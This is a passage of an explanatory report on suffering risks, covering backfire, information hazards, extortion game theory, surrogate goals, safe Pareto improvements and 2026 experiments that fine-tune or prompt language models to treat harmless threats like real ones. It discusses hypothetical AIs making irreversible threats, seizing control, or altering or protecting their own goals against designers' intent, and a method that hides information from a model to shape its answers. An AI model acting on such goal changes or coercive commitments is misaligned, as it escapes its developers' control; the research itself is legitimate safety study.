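# Backfire risks and information hazards in work to reduce suffering risks

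## What suffering risks are and how efforts to reduce them can backfire

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. The idea developed in and around the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. People who study s-risks fear that future technology could produce such suffering, by accident or on purpose. They also worry that trying to prevent such a catastrophe could make it more likely or worse. Nobody has ever observed one, so experience is little help in judging which attempts would help and which would backfire.

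In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) reserves the term "s-risk" for suffering that would exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. He therefore excludes factory farming, although Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. The philosopher Mat Rozas (2023), reviewing Baumann's later *Avoiding the Worst* in *Review of the book*, finds Baumann's threshold too restrictive and would count any future with substantial suffering. Rozas also objects to adding up total suffering. In a settled galaxy where everyone has a wonderful life apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort, the total could be astronomical, but few people would call it a catastrophe. DiGiovanni's wording excludes that case because he writes of intense and involuntary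 suffering.

S-risks also differ from existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its potential. The two overlap, but humans can't suffer once they are extinct, and a thriving humanity could still cause a great deal of suffering to others.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal, because the most efficient way to reach that goal harms a great many beings. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since most people who buy cheap meat don't want animals to suffer. A future version might involve digital minds, which are artificial systems that have, or might have, experiences or interests that matter morally. A civilisation could run enormous numbers of them as workers or research subjects without ever asking whether they suffer.

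An agential s-risk is one in which an agent causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann's examples include a sadistic dictator with advanced technology, vengeance against a hated group, and a war in which one side threatens to cause a terrible outcome unless the other yields. An agent who makes such a threat need not want suffering for its own sake, and people can invite the threat by showing what they fear.

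Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals already endure hunger, disease and predation, and if similar life were common on other planets, the total suffering would be vast. Baumann thinks this type is the least worrying because nothing observed so far suggests that the universe is full of such life. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting s-risk as incidental.

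The boundaries between types of s-risk are conventions, and sources draw them differently. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists indifference towards other groups as a motive behind agential s-risks, while Baumann treats indifference as the usual source of incidental ones. Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and suspects that they might cover only a small fraction of the real danger, much as a medieval scholar listing future weapons would have missed the atomic bomb. Rozas reports Baumann's subjective estimate that the probability of an s-risk is at least one in a thousand. Against this, DiGiovanni notes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents will have better uses for their resources than creating suffering.

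### Who works on them, and why they put them first

The main organisations are two small charities. The Center on Long-Term Risk began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its *About us* page lists its current focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one team studies how AI models pick up malevolent traits, and another works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off regardless of their original strategies.

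The Center for Reducing Suffering does research and outreach on s-risks and the ethics behind them, funded entirely by individual donations. In its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked for $200,000, which would support the equivalent of three full-time staff. Some of the early thinking on s-risks came from independent writers, above all Brian Tomasik. In his introduction to the subject, Baumann (2017) recommends Tomasik's essays on astronomical future suffering and on AI as further reading.

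Most of these people accept some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give considerably more weight to reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, than to other goals. These views range from moderate ones, which hold that a very large amount of happiness can justify some additional suffering, to the strictest, which hold that no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in the worst kinds of suffering.

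From there, DiGiovanni argues for focusing on s-risks in three steps. First, most of the beings whom present actions could affect will live in the long-term future, and people today can predictably influence that future, at least a little. Second, preventing intense suffering is among the most important things to do for those beings. Third, the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst outcomes, because replacing a terrible future with a middling one may prevent many times more suffering than replacing a middling future with one that has none.

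Each step has its critics. The possibility of backfire most directly threatens the claim about predictable influence. Rozas raises a separate problem with expected value reasoning, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how probable it is. If the outcome is bad enough, even a tiny probability makes it the top priority, which most people find hard to accept.

Not everyone who cares about the long-term future ranks s-risks first. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, may prefer to prevent human extinction so that many good lives can follow. The Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that making the future longer or larger without making it better can look dangerous to someone focused on s-risks. The same outcome may therefore count as a success for one camp and a setback for the other. This report uses the aim of reducing extreme suffering as its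 standard, though both camps can agree that fewer s-risks would be better if nothing else changed.

### Backfire risk and sign uncertainty

Backfire risk is the chance that an intervention worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. It often comes with sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the overall effect is good or bad, rather than about how large it is.

The difference affects what a donor should do. If a project will prevent between 1 and 100 units of harm, the donor knows that it will help but not how much, and more money will do more good. If it is equally likely to prevent 100 units or cause 100, more money also increases the potential damage. Sign uncertainty does not always rule out action. A donor who gives the project a 60% chance of preventing 100 units and a 40% chance of causing 100 expects a net gain of 20. But if the chance of success were 45%, the expected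 result would be a net loss of 10, and a donor who cannot defend one figure over the other does not know whether to expect net benefit or net harm.

Space settlement is an example from the s-risk literature of how an effort to reduce suffering could backfire. DiGiovanni observes that humans who spread beyond Earth could relieve natural suffering on other planets, but would also have the resources to create far more suffering than they found. The arguments for and against settlement as a remedy both rest on this increase in human power.

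Two features of the work make such cases common. Baumann points out that it lacks clear feedback, since nobody can count the s-risks prevented the way a medical charity can count recoveries. DiGiovanni adds that societies and AI systems are too complex to model except coarsely, so a plan can look sound only because its author left something out.

Researchers working on s-risks have made backfire a field of study. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) states that many intuitive approaches backfire through unintended consequences. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), from the end of that year, makes the milder claim that they "can have" such consequences. The organisation was developing tools to judge whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse, and it kept much of that research private. Outsiders can therefore examine the reasoning in the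 published memos, but there is no public tally of failed interventions.

### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

One of those memos, DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, sets out a framework that he credits to Anni Leskelä. He calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. The most important of these factors are ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of yet.

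The framework separates the target, which is the thing one wants to change, from the intervention used to change it. A target has outcome robustness if moving it in the chosen direction would be good overall. An intervention has implementation robustness if it moves the target in that direction without causing other effects that might outweigh the gain.

Suppose a town wants to reduce deaths and serious injuries in one neighbourhood. It targets traffic speed by building speed humps on the main road.

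An intervention may achieve its target and still do harm, because the target itself has bad effects. This is a failure of outcome robustness. Suppose a town installs speed humps and traffic slows as planned. Parents then let small children cross alone, drivers start glancing at their phones, and more people get hurt than before.

The intervention may also move its target in the wrong direction. Drivers brake for each speed hump, lose patience and race to the next one, so the average speed goes up. Slower traffic might still have been good for the town, but the humps failed to produce it.

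Finally, the intervention may achieve its aim but cause greater harm elsewhere. Speeds fall and pedestrians are safer, but the humps also slow ambulances. The extra deaths on the way to hospital outnumber the lives saved by slower traffic, so the intervention fails the second condition of implementation robustness.

This distinction helps show what to fix. Speed cameras might stop the racing, and they would not delay an ambulance. But they would not make parents and drivers more careful, because slow traffic makes them careless, whatever method the town uses to slow it.

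DiGiovanni's examples follow the same pattern with much larger stakes. For the first kind of failure, he asks whether it would be better for humans to settle space than for a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. He thinks the answer is unclear, though many people would immediately say yes, because "human" and "AI" futures are such broad categories that they could differ systematically in many ways, some for the better and some for the worse. For the second, he suggests that work on AI safety might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that AI takes control from humans. For the third, he suggests that the same work might make extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. He presents all three as possibilities, without assigning probabilities.

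In his account, people go wrong by checking only one part. They establish that a goal is good but forget to ask whether their project serves it, or they show that the project serves it but overlook the side effects. The parts also differ in how well they can be tested. A researcher could find out whether companies had grown complacent, much as the town can measure speeds before and after. The outcome of space settlement is too far off to observe, so any claim about it has to rest on argument.

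### Information hazards

Much work on s-risks consists of writing and talking, which can also backfire. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can do harm too. In a guide to the concept, the research group Convergence Analysis corrects two common misreadings. An information hazard is a risk, so the label can be correct even if no harm follows. The victim also need not be the person who learns the information, and in the most serious cases many other people suffer.

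Three types of information hazard from Bostrom's catalogue matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable team needs. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of options, most of them poor, and repeated discussion of one especially potent option shortens the search.

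Suppose a residents' group in the town, hoping to win more cameras, publishes a map of the roads where nobody checks speeds. Anyone could have found those roads by driving around, but the map reaches people looking for somewhere to race as well as the council. In DiGiovanni's terms, that is a disturbance of something other than the target, and an information hazard of this sort is one kind of backfire. The two categories overlap only partly. Speed humps can backfire without informing anyone, and a thief who sells weapon designs creates an information hazard without having meant to reduce any risk.

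Bostrom acknowledged that studying a catastrophic risk might do more harm than good, since people who have a good idea are tempted to share it, but he added that "one likes to believe" such study reduces risk on balance. His paper provides terms for discussing information hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

### Where researchers disagree

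Researchers hold three views on how to act. Some would intervene now on the dangers they understand best, using safeguards such as surrogate goals, which are harmless goals that designers give an AI so that threats target those goals instead of what people care about. Others would build knowledge and cooperation first and leave riskier interventions to successors who will know more. A third group doubts that anyone can tell whether an intervention helps, because the evidence supports only imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities with no good reason to choose one over the others.

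The choice among these views turns on five narrower disputes:

- Does publicity about s-risks encourage threats, or does it help people guard against them?
- Do detailed descriptions of worst cases make those cases more likely, by putting them into the minds of people or the training data of AI systems?
- Would greater moral concern for digital minds protect them, or would it lead people to create many more, some of them miserable?
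- Is an AI that has almost learned human values more dangerous, where extreme suffering is concerned, than one that has learned nothing of them?
- How much of this research should its authors publish, and whom should they tell about the rest?

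## The case for acting now with safeguards against threats

Researchers who favor intervening now think they understand threats between powerful agents well enough to act, even though they don't understand every s-risk, because threats have a structure that is easy to describe. One party makes a demand and threatens a harm, the other complies or refuses, and after a refusal the first party either carries out the threat or backs down. A designer who knows this structure can look for a change that removes the worst outcome and leaves everything else the same, and such a change has few ways to backfire.

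### When a threat pays

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* begins with two people, Alice and Bob, who each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and let p be the probability that he pays. The threat is worth making if her expected gain exceeds her expected cost:

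p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 500

This simplifies to 1,500p > 500, so p must exceed 1/3. The commitment matters because, once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the $500. If Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press the button, he expects to lose more than $1,000 by refusing, so he should pay.

Alice and Bob can both reason soundly and still reach the worst outcome. Say Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to pay, which makes the threat worth $250 to her, while Bob thinks she is only 5% likely to mean it. He refuses, she presses the button, and together they lose $10,500. If the harm were extreme suffering instead of lost money, the same mistake would produce an agential s-risk.

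The obvious remedy is to make threats unprofitable. If carrying out a threat costs c and the demand is d, the threatener profits on average only if the target pays with a probability p greater than c/(c + d), so raising c helps. Baumann gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to retaliate, carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500, and she needs him to pay more than 71% of the time. But when deterrence fails, both sides lose more than before. Baumann also warns that preparing a counterthreat can look just like preparing a threat.

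Reputation complicates the calculation for both sides. Paying a $1,000 demand may invite other extortionists and so end up costing far more, which is one reason to announce a policy of never paying. Alice may also press the button to make her next threat more believable. Baumann expects, but is not sure, that reputation works against the threatener in most cases. Better information does not settle who wins. If two AI systems could read each other's code, Alice might give up because she sees that Bob will never pay, or Bob might give in because he sees that Alice will certainly press the button. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible.

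Nobody has a dependable way to stop threats. Surrogate goals address the narrower problem of making a threat harmless when someone carries it out.

### How a surrogate goal works

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Baumann published the first account of it, and coined the name, in 2017. In that account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann explains it with a sphere of platinum. With Alice still as the threatener, it runs as follows:

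1. Bob wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Alice can demand money by threatening to kill him.
2. Before she does, Bob changes his own goals. He keeps everything he already cared about and adds a strong wish that nobody should ever make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If U stands for his old goals and V for his dislike of the sphere, he now acts on U + V.
3. Alice learns of the change and threatens to make the sphere.
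4. Bob takes this threat exactly as seriously as he would have taken the death threat. He may well pay.
5. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the world contains an odd platinum ball and Bob is still alive.

The sphere horrifies the new Bob, but it does no harm by the standard of his original goals. People can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann is thinking of advanced AI systems. An AI that controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences would be an attractive target for threats, since the strongest threat against it might be to kill people.

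Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs, so that Bob needn't worry about it in daily life. A surrogate goal of preventing murder would be useless, because a death threat would target both the old goal and the new one. Baumann also suggests making larger spheres worse than smaller ones. If Alice wants to make a stronger threat, she can then threaten to create a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

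The scheme does not protect Bob's money, since he pays as often as before. An extortionist who gains resources this way may become more dangerous. Baumann accepts this and would combine surrogate goals with other defences.

### Why Bob must respond as he did before

Bob would be no worse off if Alice carried out a threat to make the sphere. But if he ignored such threats for that reason, she would stop making them and return to the threat that works.

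In the button example, suppose the surrogate threat is that Alice will burn $500 of her own money, which costs her the same as the button. If Bob gives in to 40% of button threats, Alice expects to make $100 from each one. If he gives in to only 30% of burning threats, she expects to lose $50 on each and goes back to the button. If he gives in to 60%, she expects to make $400 and switches to burning threats, but so will people who had never thought Bob worth threatening. The threat moves to the harmless target with its profit unchanged only if he gives in to 40% of burning threats.

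Baumann calls this property threatener-neutrality and gives another reason for it. If Bob's change of goals made threateners worse off, they might punish him to discourage others from doing the same. They would target what he originally cared about, because a threat to it could have deterred him from changing.

If Bob treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to prefer either, so he has to make the harmless one slightly more effective. DiGiovanni makes this precise in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), which calls a target's policy α-concession-equivalent if it gives in to a surrogate threat as often as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α at 1.1, Bob would treat a threat to burn $500 like a button threat that cost Alice $550, so Alice would get slightly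 more pressure for her money by choosing the harmless threat. If she doubts that Bob really cares about burnt money, a larger α can compensate her for the risk.

### Private information, uncertainty and lack of credibility

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann explains how private information can defeat a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob believes that pressing the button costs Alice $500, so he makes the surrogate slightly more attractive to her by fearing the loss of just $450. If Alice has found a way to press the button for $300, she will keep using that threat because it is still cheaper. Bob could guard against a surprise of this size by lowering the surrogate's price below $300, but that would weaken his position in every negotiation.

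Baumann's model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) can be used to estimate the loss by letting the two sides bargain over the payment, R, instead of fixing it at $1,000. Let T be the harm to the target, C the cost to the threatener and α the threat's credibility between 0 and 1 (this α is unrelated to the one in DiGiovanni's definition). Compared with having no deal, the target gains αT − R and the threatener gains αC + R. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from agreement, maximises the product of these gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives R = α(T − C)/2. With T at $10,000, C at $500 and full credibility, Bob pays $4,750. If he makes the surrogate threat cost the threatener only $300 to carry out, he pays $4,850. The extra $100 is cheap if it turns a ruinous threat into a harmless one, but Bob also pays it in all the cases that would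 have ended peacefully. Baumann concedes that the right no-deal outcome is debatable, so these sums are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Changing circumstances cause similar trouble even when nobody hides anything. Advances in mining could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or industry could use up the platinum, and either change would upset the balance between the two threats. A better surrogate would become easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal did, and for the same reasons, but Baumann expects such a goal to be difficult to specify. The problem grows when several people share the original goal. A threat to kill Bob also puts pressure on his family, but if each relative has chosen a different surrogate, threatening Bob's sphere puts pressure only on Bob, so Alice may prefer the death threat.

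Alice may also doubt that Bob really holds the surrogate goal. People usually infer what someone values from how that person behaves. Bob's behaviour shows daily that he wants to live, but a well-chosen surrogate never affects his daily life, so he gives no sign of caring about spheres. He could build credibility by spending money on a campaign against them, but that money would be wasted. Baumann suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem if designers can make the systems' goals open to inspection. If the scheme fails only because Alice thinks Bob is bluffing, she threatens his original goal and he responds as he would have without a surrogate, so he is no worse off. For people worried about backfire, this is one of the scheme's most attractive features.

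Eliezer Yudkowsky, who arrived at a similar idea independently, doubts that such an agent would leave its goals as designed. Once Bob dreads the sphere, he has the same reason to protect this new goal from threats that he once had to protect his life, so he might adopt a second surrogate or delete the first. Baumann answers that Bob could commit to keeping his new goals, but admits he does not know how to build such a commitment.

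### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Whether a deal is one usually depends on what would have happened without it, which the two parties in a conflict may disagree about. An SPI avoids this disagreement by improving on whatever would have happened.

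DiGiovanni gives a general definition of an SPI. Let Γ = (A, u) be a game, where A contains the actions open to the agents and u gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. Let p be the list of programs the agents will use to choose their actions, and P the set of lists they might use. An SPI is a transformation f such that, for every p in P, each agent's payoff in Γ under f(p) is at least as high as under p.

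In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, people hand the game to representatives, such as AI systems, without knowing how they will play. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ. Their employers may give them a different game, Γˢ, to play instead. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i and every admissible Π,

with a strict gain for someone in at least one possible outcome. Two assumptions decide which Π are admissible. First, representatives never use an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, so deleting it changes nothing. Second, they play games of the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), the second assumption becomes the requirement that some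 isomorphism φ satisfies φ(Π(G)) = Π(G′).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, and so each may refuse a deal to toss a coin for who gets to win. In their version the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so nobody expects it to happen. The drivers nevertheless agree to settle the matter by playing a second game on paper, and to turn its result into actions and payments as follows:

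| Choices on paper (first driver, second driver) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | How the drivers produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Run a lottery between a crash and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 5 |
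| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 4 |

The lottery leads to a crash with probability 5/12. Every new payoff equals half the old one plus 2.5, so the paper game has the same structure as Chicken and the drivers should play it the same way. No outcome is worse for either driver, and a clash costs each of them 2 instead of 9, without their having to agree on who would have won.

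Some games have no SPI. The scheme above requires a useful outcome that the players would never have reached by themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that more SPIs become possible if players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. If they can sell an outside investor a contract that pays according to the result, SPIs exist in essentially every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, their new methods produced SPIs much more often than earlier ones. These results apply to mathematical games between players who can make binding commitments, and do not establish how often real rivals could make them.

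Renegotiation is another way to build an SPI. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that act as they otherwise would, but replace a wasteful clash with something better for both sides if the other side's program does the same. In the agenda's example, two agents bargain over the values of a future AI. One insists on 50%, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both agents make the same demands, but when those demands clash, both try to seize control without the device.

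The case for acting now is strongest for safeguards against threats. Making an AI more accommodating to reduce conflict may leave it open to exploitation, while making it tougher may provoke conflict. DiGiovanni argues that these SPIs avoid both dangers because each side makes the same demands as before. They also don't require the parties to share an idea of fairness. They are designed to reduce the damage done when bargaining fails without changing the rest of the bargain.

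### What happens when people know about the agreement

The main published objection is that people will change their behaviour once they know that conflict has become less damaging. The formal definition holds fixed how the representatives play, but their employers could still choose tougher representatives.

A story about bandits illustrates the problem. A merchant sends goods worth $10 through a forest, and bandits demand a share. The merchant and the bandits each spend $1 on food. If the bandits come armed and the guards pay, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest. If the guards resist, the fight destroys the goods and injures everyone. Now the two sides agree that the bandits will come unarmed and the guards will respond as though they had weapons. In this table, the merchant's payoff comes first:

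| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Guards pay | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Guards resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the guards go on paying, both sides gain. But a merchant who knows that the bandits will be unarmed does better by hiring guards who resist, which yields 9 instead of 4. Against such guards the bandits still prefer to come unarmed, because they get −1 rather than −2. They used to get 3, so they would do better to refuse the agreement or find other work. The bandits' loss is no cause for concern, but the same logic applies to rangers who charge for keeping the forest safe. When the rangers quit, the merchant loses the route and everyone ends up worse off. Guards who resist can also become more common without anyone planning it, if the merchants who happen to have them prosper.

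Oesterheld accepts that this can happen. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying it would be "problematic" if he made many decisions differently for twenty years because he knew his AI would eventually have a surrogate goal. But he replies that people can often avoid the problem. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Similarly, two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them can bind themselves by contract to pay the lawyers according to the results of the safer game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the substitute threat, but their fees depend on taking it seriously. Oesterheld concedes that a client could still choose a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. The critic who raised the objection suspects that people are better at spotting aggressive lawyers than they realise.

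Another objection is that the parties may favour different SPIs and have to bargain over which to adopt. One of them may also refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one later. Oesterheld regards the need to bargain as a limitation of the method, not a reason to reject it, because in some games any SPI that cannot be improved further makes one outcome drastically better. He has also pointed out a gap in the theory, since showing that an SPI beats the agents' default way of playing does not show that it beats every other option they have, and they may have reason to choose something else.

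The objection refutes any claim that surrogate goals work automatically. It is weakest for an AI that has the surrogate goal from the start and makes every relevant decision itself. It is much stronger for a company that keeps retraining and replacing its negotiators after learning that conflict has become less harmful.

### How much change the scheme can absorb

An invented example helps to show how large these effects would have to be. Suppose a target refuses 20% of the threats it receives and the threatener always carries out a refused threat, doing 100 units of harm. Giving in to a threat costs 5 units. The expected loss per threat is:

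0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24

If the target adopts a surrogate goal that deflects 90% of executed threats onto something harmless, the expected harm from refused threats falls from 20 to 2. The expected loss from giving in stays at 4, so the total expected loss per threat falls from 24 to 6, and the scheme backfires only if threats become more than four times as frequent. If the surrogate deflects only 20%, the total falls to 20, and the scheme backfires if threats become more than 1.2 times as frequent. Publicity about what people fear could contribute to such an increase.

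The same figures can test the bandit objection if we hold the number of threats constant but assume the target refuses more often because it believes refusal is now safe. At 20% deflection, the scheme backfires if the refusal rate rises from 20% to slightly more than 25%. At 90% deflection, even a target that refused every threat would expect to lose only 10 units per threat, far less than 24.

The room for error is therefore large for a good surrogate and almost zero for a poor one. If a designer deploys a surrogate that deflects few threats, the harm comes from people trusting it as though it deflected most of them. Nobody has measured the deflection rate for any real surrogate goal.

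### The 2026 agenda and the two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's agenda argues that advanced AI systems could make threats and demands more dangerous because they may be able to commit themselves in ways that humans can't. It describes two AIs disputing a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Each locks in its demand before discovering that the other has done the same, so the successors together demand 120% of the resource and neither can back down.

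Each AI has a reason not to include an escape clause that drops its 60% demand if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. Such a clause would give its rival a reason to make a high demand and wait for it to give way. An SPI would keep both demands at 60% and change what happens when they conflict. The AIs might, for example, agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

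If SPIs help everyone, capable AIs may adopt them without encouragement, and DiGiovanni thinks they probably will. He argues for working on SPIs now because someone could first prevent AIs from adopting them. For example, developers worried about misalignment might forbid an AI ever to change its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even when one would prevent further disaster. DiGiovanni suggests that the developers could have added an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted. Part of the case for acting now is that such an exception is easy to write in advance and may be impossible to add later.

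Promoting SPIs could also undermine them. An AI that expects its conflicts to be harmless has less reason to moderate its demands, just as an insured driver may take less care. Its rivals can foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure them. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. The stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the demands it would have made had it known all along that the other side would not join. An AI that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its rival would stay out. In that case, the availability of an SPI has raised its demands and made real conflict with non-participants more likely. DiGiovanni does not yet know whether rivals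 would insist on the stricter condition.

If an AI is to have a surrogate goal, it should adopt that goal before its demands are chosen. It then has a stake in the surrogate threats those demands may provoke. If its makers choose the demands first, they can make reckless ones on its behalf. Someone who persuaded AI companies to plan for surrogate goals but got this order wrong could cause all sides to demand more and leave fewer rivals willing to cooperate.

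The agenda's practical proposals are modest for this reason. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments that rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs where they would plainly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. The tests would begin with chat conversations and move towards negotiations between AI agents. He warns that interventions based on the results could have large, harmful side effects, so he intends to concentrate on clear mistakes and leave models' general bargaining style alone. In a separate guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), he explains how to begin the work and which mistakes he would count as unambiguous. So far he has only anecdotal evidence that models reason poorly about SPIs. He plans to ask AI companies to keep the option of SPIs open where that takes little effort, but not to make expensive changes to training.

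### Experiments with language models

Only one set of experiments has tested whether an AI can hold a surrogate goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and did their fine-tuning in April 2024.

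The team used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to say whether the target should give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it would say yes.

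They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as a model had answered the matching ordinary threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step prompting:** they asked a model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation.
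- **Three-step prompting with fine-tuned translation:** they used the same procedure, but first trained GPT-3.5 on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model decides in a fresh conversation so that the researchers can hide from it the fact that a threat is harmless. A model with that information might refuse. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model cannot treat the two threats differently.

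The team scored each method by the mean squared difference, across scenarios, between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat and the untreated model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original responses, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting was much worse. The order was the same for every model, although GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that the team had three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

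The researchers also looked for side effects, which matter directly for backfire risk. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference in these scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model. Simple prompting changed them by slightly more than 5% when the model reasoned step by step, and by over 10% when it did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

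These results support one link in the argument by showing that simple methods can make a language model treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one without greatly disturbing its other behaviour. However, the team first had to write detailed instructions to get varied and sensible responses from the models. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

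The researchers wrote every threat in the experiments themselves, so no opponent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, whether to threaten it or whether to go back to the original target. The results therefore do not show whether the deflection rate would be closer to 90% or 20%, and the outcome of the invented example depended on that rate. The models' owners also had no chance to become more aggressive in the way the merchant did. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the only choice was to give in or not. The team notes that real targets may have other options, such as running advertisements to counter a smear campaign, and that it is then unclear what response to burnt money would be equivalent. For such cases, the team proposes measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

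## The case for building knowledge and cooperation first

Surrogate goals are among the best-studied tools against s-risks, but nobody knows how many threats one would deflect in practice, or how much harder people would bargain once they relied on it. Some researchers conclude that it is too early to urge AI companies to adopt such tools. They would spend the next few years doing research, training people and building good relations with those who develop and govern AI, and intervene directly once they know more.

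Preparation keeps much of its value when plans change. A surrogate goal designed for one kind of AI is useless if companies switch to another, but a researcher who understands how AI systems bargain can work on whichever kind comes next. Mistakes also tend to do less harm at the planning stage. If a campaigner persuades a company to build a flawed surrogate goal into its AI, rival AIs may respond by committing irreversibly to tougher demands, which will remain even if the company removes the goal. The company may also stop listening to the campaigner, and perhaps to everyone else who worries about s-risks.

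### What waiting is worth

Delay can make sense when a project is irreversible and further study would reveal whether it helps. The project in the earlier example has a 60% chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of causing 100, so a charity that launches it now expects to prevent 20 units on balance. If nobody can reverse the project, but a two-year study would reveal whether it helps, a charity that waits and launches only if the project helps expects to prevent 0.6 × 100 = 60 units.

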